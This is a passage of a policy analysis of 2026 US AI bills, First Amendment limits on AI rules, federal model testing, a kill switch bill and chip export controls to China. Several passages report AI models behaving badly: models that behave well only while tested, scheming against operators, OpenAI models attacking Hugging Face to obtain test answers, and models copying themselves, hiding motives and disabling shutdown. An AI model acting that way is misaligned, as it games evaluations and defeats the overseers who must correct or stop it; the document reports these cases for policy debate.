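Blackburn worked with the White House on her draft, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026), and called it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, but it is much stricter than the White House framework. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the draft would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities," almost the same groups she mentioned when she abandoned the moratorium.

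The draft would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. The detailed text applies this duty to chatbots, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission would write the minimum safeguards. A separate title would let federal and state attorneys general, and private individuals, sue developers over harms ranging from death to reputational injury and psychological anguish.

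It would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The repeal would take effect two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. Section 230 probably never covered text that a company's own model generates, so repeal would affect social media more than AI developers. ITIF, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, objects in *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) that provisions like this have little to do with AI.

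The draft addresses catastrophic risk through an Energy Department evaluation program, which would study how likely a loss of control is and how likely adversaries are to weaponize AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) reports that developers would have to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a model if they refused. The foundation argues that this would create another target for foreign spies. It counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014, and notes that in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

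People who support regulation because of China should take this objection seriously, because a copy of the weights in a government office is one more copy that China could steal. But the objection is only to moving the weights, and officials could test a model on the developer's own computers instead.

An earlier outline, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* (December 2025), went further on catastrophic risk. It would have required large frontier developers to manage such risk under written protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, it would have preempted state laws on the same subject. It would also have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American businesses before exporting them to China. None of these provisions appears in her office's summary of the March draft.

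The provision in the March draft that most directly affects Chinese companies would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. Without such an agent, an American suing a Chinese developer that has no US office has to use a slow international procedure. The Foundation for American Innovation supports this requirement.

Blackburn's draft would leave generally applicable state laws in place, although she promises "one federal rulebook." The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns clients that many state laws on transparency and bias audits may survive. On speech, the draft would require annual outside audits of high-risk systems for political bias and write Trump's order against "woke AI" into law.

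### Safety disclosures as compelled speech

Opponents can argue that a law like SB 53 compels speech on a disputed scientific and political question. A developer whose staff think that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, or that the state's categories make no sense, must still discuss its product as a possible cause of mass death, and the state can penalize it for a misleading answer.

Courts are usually suspicious of compelled speech, but they give states more freedom to make businesses disclose facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, as long as the requirement reasonably serves the state's purpose and is not unduly burdensome. Many ordinary warnings and labels easily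 pass this test.

The disclosure law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) did not qualify for the lenient standard. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that this probably compelled companies to give opinions on contested political questions. The state therefore had to meet a much stricter test, which the court found it was unlikely to do.

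Opponents of SB 53 have an even better precedent from the month before. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The judges objected to making companies give their opinion on a risk, which a catastrophic risk assessment also requires.

Still, most of SB 53 looks defensible. Some of its disclosures are factual, such as whether someone stole a model's weights or whether an outside evaluator tested the model. A framework mostly describes what the company does. The published risk assessments are more vulnerable because they involve judgment. But the risks in *NetChoice v. Bonta* came from lawful content that the state considered bad for children, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If a court applied the strict test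 anyway, California's interest in preventing mass deaths would be far more compelling than its interest in finding out how X defines extremism. The state would still have to show that it could not achieve the same thing by requiring less speech, for example through confidential reports.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought a related case. In December 2025 it sued to block the California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, so it stayed in force as the suit continued. Training data is a different subject from catastrophic risk, but the refusal is a bad sign for developers who hope to defeat every disclosure law with the First Amendment.

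### Who decides what a model may say

Many Republicans are less worried about disclosure than about officials who use "safety" as an excuse to impose their politics. An agency that can delay a valuable product can press the company for changes without issuing an order. The White House framework's recommendation against coercion responds to this fear.

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed the day the Action Plan was released in July 2025, came from the same fear. It criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Founding Fathers, in pictures users asked for. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay for removing its model.

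The government may choose what it buys, so the order is on fairly safe legal ground as long as it affects only the government's own models. The danger is that companies will change the models they sell to everyone, since training a separate one for federal agencies is expensive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the order for this reason in August 2025, arguing that the government was using its contracts to push developers toward its own views and that they would abandon bias-reduction work that makes models more accurate. An official who threatened to cancel a contract over a chatbot's political answers would be acting much like the officials whose conduct the White House later asked Congress to prohibit.

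Blackburn's bias audits raise a more serious problem because they would apply to private systems. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts, the Supreme Court said that the government may not interfere with private speech to produce what it considers a better balance of opinions. An audit of whether a chatbot is too hard on conservative politicians is much closer to what the Court rejected than an audit of whether a hiring system discriminates against Republicans.

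xAI made the same complaint from the other side of politics when it sued Colorado over the state's AI Act in April 2026, arguing that the law would make it change the outputs of its model Grok to fit Colorado's view of discrimination. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law, which removed much of the reason for the suit before any court had settled the speech question.

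The case for fearing federal power over AI grew stronger in 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by blocking access for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that officials gave no public explanation. Cato wanted stronger protection for speech in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would only require the commerce secretary to study the matter.

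The episode supports Cato's point that officials can take a model away from the public on security grounds. But they did so without any AI safety law. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court could give developers more protection than they have now, if it also limited the use of older powers.

The law already forbids some of what Cruz fears. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. But victims have trouble enforcing this rule. Kraus notes that in the same year the Court rejected a challenge to the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of personal injury that lets someone sue. A new right to redress would therefore be useful whichever party was in power.

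### Whether a model's output is speech

Free-speech objections to rules on what models tell users depend on whether the First Amendment covers a model's output. Kraus calls the question "largely uncharted." The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed and wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She did let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

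The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, had urged an immediate appeal. It believes a chatbot's words are protected like words that reach people through any other technology, and fears the ruling would let the government control what people can ask and learn.

The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson defend a similar position in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They base their argument on the rights of the people who build a model and, above all, of the people who use it to find information and to write, and do not claim that the model itself has rights. Peter Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no human at the company means to communicate any particular answer, and often nobody there knows what the answer will be. He also warns that full protection would make it very hard to regulate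 dangerous outputs.

Volokh and his colleagues have the better argument about users. A law against chatbots that criticize the president would plainly censor the people who wanted to read the criticism, whoever or whatever wrote it. But not every output is protected. Courts have long allowed liability for defamation and fraud, and in 1997 a federal appeals court let a murder victim's family sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. A model's instructions for making a nerve agent are unlikely to get more protection than that manual did.

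Blackburn's duty of care is much harder to defend against free speech objections than a rule about nerve agents. It covers foreseeable harm to users in general, and a frank answer about suicide, abortion or war may foreseeably upset someone, so a cautious company would have its model refuse to discuss such subjects. EFF and FIRE have made this argument for years against the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn included in her draft. The White House framework also warns Congress against ambiguous standards for content and "open-ended liability." Supporters can reply that courts routinely apply standards of reasonable care to other products, and that a company which designs a chatbot to keep a distressed child talking has made a choice about design as well as speech. That reply is stronger for design features than for the content of a particular answer.

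### The contrast with Chinese censorship

China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and its models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Cruz treats this as a reason for the US to win the AI race. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, he argues that the leading country's values will shape the technology, so the world should want AI with Western rather than authoritarian values.

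This gives people outside the United States a reason to care who wins, which the race argument otherwise lacks. But if American models are better because the state does not dictate their opinions, then federal pressure for political neutrality makes them slightly less worth defending, a conclusion Cruz's allies may not like. The contrast is not an argument against testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, since a country can do that and still let its models criticize the government.

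The contrast with China has no direct legal force, because American courts do not decide First Amendment cases by considering what China would do. But rivalry with China can justify a law that affects speech. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied on the government's aim of stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users. Because that aim was unrelated to the opinions expressed on the app, the Court applied a less strict test than it uses for censorship.

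### Testing, security and physical harm

The reasoning in the TikTok case would help defend most rules on testing and security. A duty to guard model weights against theft regulates conduct for reasons unrelated to any message, as do limits on dangerous experiments and a requirement to be able to shut a model down. Even if such a rule made publishing a model more expensive, courts would probably treat the effect on speech as incidental and ask only whether the rule served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary.

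Licensing is legally riskier because, if publishing a model is speech, a rule that forbids release until an official approves looks like a prior restraint, the restriction American courts distrust most. In the closest precedent, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in 1999 that the government could not require a license to export encryption source code, because programmers use code to communicate ideas. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never replaced it. Developers of open-weight models would still cite the opinion, although people don't read model weights as they do source code. A license for a commercial chatbot would be easier to defend if officials could refuse it only for specific dangers, such as help with weapons.

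Testing still involves some judgment of content, since evaluators read what a model writes to find out whether it helps with a biological weapon. Such a test is easier to defend on free speech grounds because the evaluators judge whether the answer would help kill people rather than whether its opinions are acceptable. A test for "disinformation" or "harmful bias" would be much easier to attack.

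This gives lawmakers a good reason to define catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, as California and New York do. SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information also keeps the law from covering most ordinary speech. But there is little evidence that the First Amendment was the original motive. Before the Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024, California's SB 1047 already used mass casualties and very large damage as its threshold and had a similar exclusion for public information. The bill's sponsors had other reasons to keep the definition narrow. They were worried about disasters, and a broader bill would have drawn more opponents.

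Not all the bills are limited to physical harm. The risks in Blackburn's evaluation program include the "erosion of civil liberties" alongside loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. An official could much more easily use that phrase to justify testing models for their politics than a standard based on the number of deaths.

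## The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and rivalry as a reason to regulate

The Energy Department testing program in Blackburn's draft closely follows an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to the department, partly to test whether a foreign adversary could use them as weapons. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the senators introduced it on September 29, 2025, while the White House was warning that regulation could hurt the country in its competition with China.

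### What S. 2938 would require

The bill applies to anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold California uses in SB 53. Unlike SB 53, it has no lighter duties for smaller companies, so a startup that heavily modified a large open-weight model would have the same obligations as OpenAI. As in Blackburn's draft, developers could not release a model unless they took part in the testing program and handed over the model's code, training data and weights on request. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

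This falls just short of licensing, because the department could not reject a model that did badly in the tests. The developer would get a formal report on the risks and could then release the model anyway. But the bill does not say what counts as taking part in the testing or set a deadline for the department to finish, so officials who wanted to hold back a model could keep asking for more material.

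The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The definition covers loss of control, weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a model deceives the people who run it. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, which goes well beyond catastrophic risk. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Its definition of loss of control includes any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction," which chatbots often do. Such a broad definition may not matter much while the department is only collecting data, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which models to ban.

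The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and propose ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing. The department would also develop options, including "potential nationalization," for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might change itself to escape their control. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt any of these measures, and the testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

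S. 2938 does not name China, but its "foreign adversaries" are the countries on a federal list that includes China. The bill treats these countries as possible users of American models, not as possible thieves of them. It does not require developers to protect their model weights, although theft is the danger that connects the security argument most closely to China. In a press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), both sponsors mainly criticized AI companies for neglecting the risks of their products and did not dwell on the rivalry with China.

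The bill would leave state laws in place. It requires no public statements about risk, so the compelled speech objection to SB 53 is weaker against it. But its ban on releasing an open-weight model before the developer complies could still look like a prior restraint.

### The 2024 bill named for American dominance

The title of an earlier Senate bill emphasized the rivalry far more. Mitt Romney, a retiring Utah Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024 with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. Its findings warn that terrorists or hostile governments could use advanced AI to cause widespread harm. The bill says the government should address extreme risks while ensuring that American industry can keep "an advantage over foreign adversaries."

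Despite its title, the bill is a stricter safety measure than S. 2938. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to the full text in AGORA. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to run an evaluation, designed by the office, of how much the model adds to a person's ability to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the results, and could prohibit the release if the developer had not reduced these risks enough. The developer could appeal to the commerce secretary. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

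The Romney bill would also require developers to follow federal cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights from theft, and would require companies that sell advanced chips or cloud computing to check who their foreign customers are. However, the office could require tests only for dangerous help with weapons or hacking, so a model that was likely to escape its developer's control could still pass.

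The bill had no real chance of passing because its sponsors introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended. AIP's legislative tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists no further action.

### Choosing between Energy and Commerce

Hawley and Blumenthal did not explain their choice of the Energy Department in their statements introducing S. 2938, but other lawmakers had already argued for it. Senator Luján's office had promoted a separate bill to build government facilities for testing AI. Its *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) argued that the department has "the strongest technical expertise in AI" of any federal agency because of its national laboratories. The laboratories also have large supercomputers and long experience with classified work.

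The department's expertise in nuclear weapons is another advantage. A tester who does not know the secrets of bomb design will struggle to tell whether a chatbot has revealed one. The department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic on a tool to detect when an AI system is providing knowledge useful for nuclear weapons, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Teams Up With AI Company on Tool*.

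But Chinese spies have also long targeted the laboratories. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in January 2026 a group of senators warned that Chinese nationals with access to the laboratories could compromise the Genesis Mission, the department's own AI project. It also reported that Chinese espionage in the 1990s obtained secrets about all deployed US nuclear warheads. This history strengthens the Foundation for American Innovation's objection to giving the department copies of model weights, although S. 2938 allows officials to ask for the weights but does not require them to.

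The Commerce Department already has CAISI. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, recommends expanding CAISI into a larger national body. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat whose own bill relies on Commerce, said in September 2026 that AI safety belonged where the public could see it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

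Secrecy is a problem with S. 2938. Hawley promised the bill would keep the American people better informed, yet it calls for classified testing and does not require the department to publish anything. Some results must stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen would be useful to a terrorist. The department could still publish its testing standards, the time each review took and a general verdict on each model.

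The Trump administration has moved the work further into the security agencies. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standards for which models the framework covers and makes the final decision on each one. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that this leaves no outside experts to catch the agency's errors. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, advises against basing an AI safety agency in the Defense Department or the intelligence community because their legal restrictions on dealing with Americans would make it hard to work with American companies.

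Five Democratic senators complained in August 2026 that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), posted by Senator Schiff's office, argues that clear standards "will strengthen, not weaken, national security" by preserving the incentive to build and use trusted American models, a version of the security argument that should also appeal to companies.

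The Department of Energy is probably better suited to testing for weapons risks, and the Department of Commerce to writing rules and dealing with companies. Congress can use both, as the testing bill that Luján promoted would.

### Delay and unreliable tests

The strongest argument against S. 2938 based on the race with China is that testing could take a long time. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog, points out in its *Review* (2025) that the bill gives the department a new job but no new money. The blog calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The bill's text gives some support to that prediction, since it orders officials to recommend licensing requirements before they know the test results.

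Hawley responds that the government already does some of this testing informally and that he would like to "firm it up." If officials are testing most leading models before release anyway, a legal duty would add less delay than it seems. But companies would have to wait for a slow review, which they can ignore while testing is voluntary. A time limit like the 90 days in the Romney bill would address much of the objection.

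The tests may also miss the most dangerous behavior, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test ends. A false "safe" result could do harm, especially if a company used it to reassure customers. The sponsors can reply that the program is meant to improve testing methods, and that a flawed test would not keep a safe model off the market because the department could not reject models.

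Timing is a harder problem, because the bill's main penalty is to bar developers from releasing a model, but a model can escape or attack other systems while its developer is still testing it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that evaluations should be mandatory during development and internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve models' written reasoning so that investigators could trace what the models had done, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

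### The kill switch bill and the request for a vote

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models or cut off users. The bill would cover any company that earns at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

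The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to use these powers after a serious incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million in damage. The order would stay in force during an appeal, and disobeying it could cost up to $20 million a day. Like S. 2938, the bill neither names China nor preempts state safety laws.

Representative Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the government's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic's models. The bill's text fits neither case well. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that the attack did not count, although the government could reply that the models had left the controlled environment. In Anthropic's case, the worry was about what the models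 could do, but the bill would let the secretary issue an order only after an incident.

A kill switch may also fail when it is most needed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* noted that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. And no company can switch off an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. But most malfunctions will not involve a model that outwits its developer, and a tested shutdown procedure would be useful for those. Businesses that depend on a model also worry that a government order could suddenly disrupt their operations, as TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported. The bill would direct Homeland Security to consider letting companies fall back on an earlier version.

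Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, used the race argument to defend the bill. He said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and argued that companies able to control their agents will release them sooner and win more customers. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to make their agents controllable, and the law's main benefit would be to force careless companies to do so.

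In September, amid public warnings from AI company employees, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. They wrote that recent hacks by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate to demand mandatory, independent evaluations and the preservation of state laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. His objection to a moratorium does not apply to S. 2938, which doesn't contain one.

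### Whether the security argument won Republican support

Few Republicans have signed on to these bills. The Romney bill had two Republican sponsors, Romney and Jerry Moran of Kansas. S. 2938 also has two, Hawley and Blackburn. Blackburn joined in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), in the same week she released her own draft. She sits on the Commerce Committee, which has the bill. According to the post, she might have enough influence to get it considered there, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. The Romney bill never got a vote, and S. 2938 had not received one when its sponsors wrote their letter.

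So a title about American dominance attracted no more Republicans than a title about risk. This is weak evidence, because the Romney bill had only two weeks to find supporters. But Republicans have been more willing to support government testing that puts no duties on companies. Senator Luján's office listed three Republicans among the five original sponsors of the TEST AI Act, including John Thune, now the Senate majority leader. That bill would build up the government's ability to test AI without making developers hand over their models. The administration's own review of frontier models is also voluntary. Many Republicans seem to accept the security argument's account of the danger but not its third premise, that companies won't take enough care unless the law makes them.

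Stressing the rivalry may backfire by reminding Republicans why they oppose regulation. At a subcommittee hearing that Hawley chaired on September 30, Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that the country had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa said she did not want to "fall behind China." Blumenthal used the hearing to urge support for S. 2938. Hawley, who was preparing a separate bill on liability, compared AI agents to any other product and said that a company should be responsible if it recklessly builds an agent that shuts down a hospital or a bank.

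## Bills that restrict chips and Chinese models instead of American developers

Republicans who resist new duties for American AI developers have been much more willing to restrict trade with China. Developers need many thousands of specialized chips to train and run a frontier model. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and the US government has limited their sale to China since 2022. Three bills from 2025 would tighten the limits: the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. None of them would override state AI laws or require developers to test their models. But they would put duties on Nvidia, which has used its own version of the race argument to oppose the bills.

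### The GAIN AI Act and the H200 decision

Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the "dual mandate" letter, sponsored the GAIN AI Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would have required companies to certify, before shipping advanced chips to China or another country of concern, that American customers had already had the chance to buy them. The sponsors reasoned that because chips were scarce, each one sold to a Chinese laboratory left an American laboratory or startup without one. Nvidia replied that it never left American customers short to serve foreign ones.

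The Senate passed the bill in October 2025 as part of its version of the NDAA. The technology industry was divided, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips in huge quantities, supported the bill. The White House did not support it, and negotiators left it out of the final text of December 7, which also omitted preemption.

The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump kept off the Chinese market, but it is far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The Commerce Department published the rule in January 2026, and officials now consider each application separately. Banks's office says the rule incorporates the core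 principles of GAIN AI, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Part of a bill that Congress had dropped therefore became policy, but as a condition on sales that Warren and many of the bill's other supporters opposed.

### Congressional review of chip exports

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the H200 decision with the AI OVERWATCH Act. His draft covered every chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Mast's committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review and potentially block a license. Opponents of the bill included David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

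Mast's committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) compares the bill's review to the one Congress has conducted for foreign arms sales since 1976. But since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a measure that the president can veto to stop an arms sale, and it has never stopped one this way. A similar review of chips would mainly give opponents a month's notice and a chance to embarrass the administration.

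The committee's list of dangers, which includes cyber operations, autonomous weapons and the development of nuclear weapons, overlaps with the harms in California's SB 53. But Mast is worried about the computing power available to the Chinese military, not about how an American company builds its models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later demanded mandatory evaluations of American models, still supported his bill. So did China hawks at FDD Action, the lobbying arm of a national security think tank.

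Banks wrote a Senate version that was easier for the president to accept. It would put into law for 18 months Trump's ban on selling the most advanced chips to countries of concern. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply or let unauthorized users access the chips remotely, and it could not give blanket approvals. Banks also wanted the department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy."

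### Tracking chips after they leave the country

Smugglers can evade limits on direct sales by buying chips through a company in a third country. The US House version of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the commerce secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was being used by someone else, or had been tampered with. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored the House bill, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version.

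The bill does not specify a method. In the method that researchers discuss most, a server at a known location sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a fast reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. This can show that a chip is still somewhere near Singapore, for example, but not which building it is in. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, although the lack of a reply would be a reason to investigate.

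Within a year the secretary would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to check what kind of work a chip is doing and to change how a stolen chip functions. The secretary could then require some of them. The bill does not name China, and its requirements cover exports to every foreign country. Its findings describe a possible benefit for chipmakers. If tracking works, the government could relax other export rules and let allies buy more chips.

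The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In September, trade groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to keep it out of the defense bill. They argued that "merely creating the impression" of deeper government control over American technology would make foreigners distrust that technology.

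Some evidence supports the trade groups' concern. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, citing American lawmakers' plans to track chips. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors. But Chinese officials had their own reasons to discourage purchases, and the bill initially requires only that a chip's location be verified. The trade groups have a stronger case against the later mechanisms, because German customers would also worry about a feature that lets the US government disable their chips. The bill does require the secretary to study whether such features would create new vulnerabilities.

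### Whether sales to China shorten the American lead

Both sides of the dispute over chip sales to China accept that the United States should stay ahead in AI. Those who want stricter controls argue that computing power is what China lacks most, since it has plenty of engineers and electricity. More chips would let Chinese laboratories train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer used the race argument against President Trump, a Republican, at a news conference during Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. He said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race." A White House spokesman replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow overseas and that Trump had the strictest export controls in modern history.

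Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, believes the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. A company that buys Nvidia chips also trains its engineers in Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive to change suppliers later. If Washington stops the sales, Chinese companies will learn to use chips from Huawei, their largest domestic supplier, and their payments will fund its research. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports Huang's warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disagrees and would sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

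The H200 decision tested Huang's argument, and the results so far give it little support. Nvidia received licenses in May 2026 but said they had not generated much interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter. If Chinese buyers have little interest in a chip they are allowed to buy, permission alone will not keep them dependent on American technology. Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, so Huawei may get its protected market whatever Washington does. Critics feared that the decision would shorten the American lead, but with sales this low, it probably has not yet done so by much. One quarter of sales is too little evidence to settle the question for either side.

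Both sides also have commercial interests. Nvidia loses revenue when it can't sell to China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips. These interests help explain why Anthropic was the notable exception among the large AI companies and suppliers whose trade groups lobbied against the bills, though they aren't a reason to dismiss either side's argument.

### The Nvidia hearings

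The dispute drew far more attention in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which it denies. Officials suspect the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. Huang resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

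House investigators questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' summary, reported in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Two days later, he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee and told its Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that Nvidia had long denied this.

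Huang said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centers, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied giving the former executive any confidential information. He said Nvidia had deployed its own technology to detect smuggling but that "no company alone can stop smuggling." He also told the senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which was the stated aim of the GAIN AI Act, a bill Nvidia had fought.

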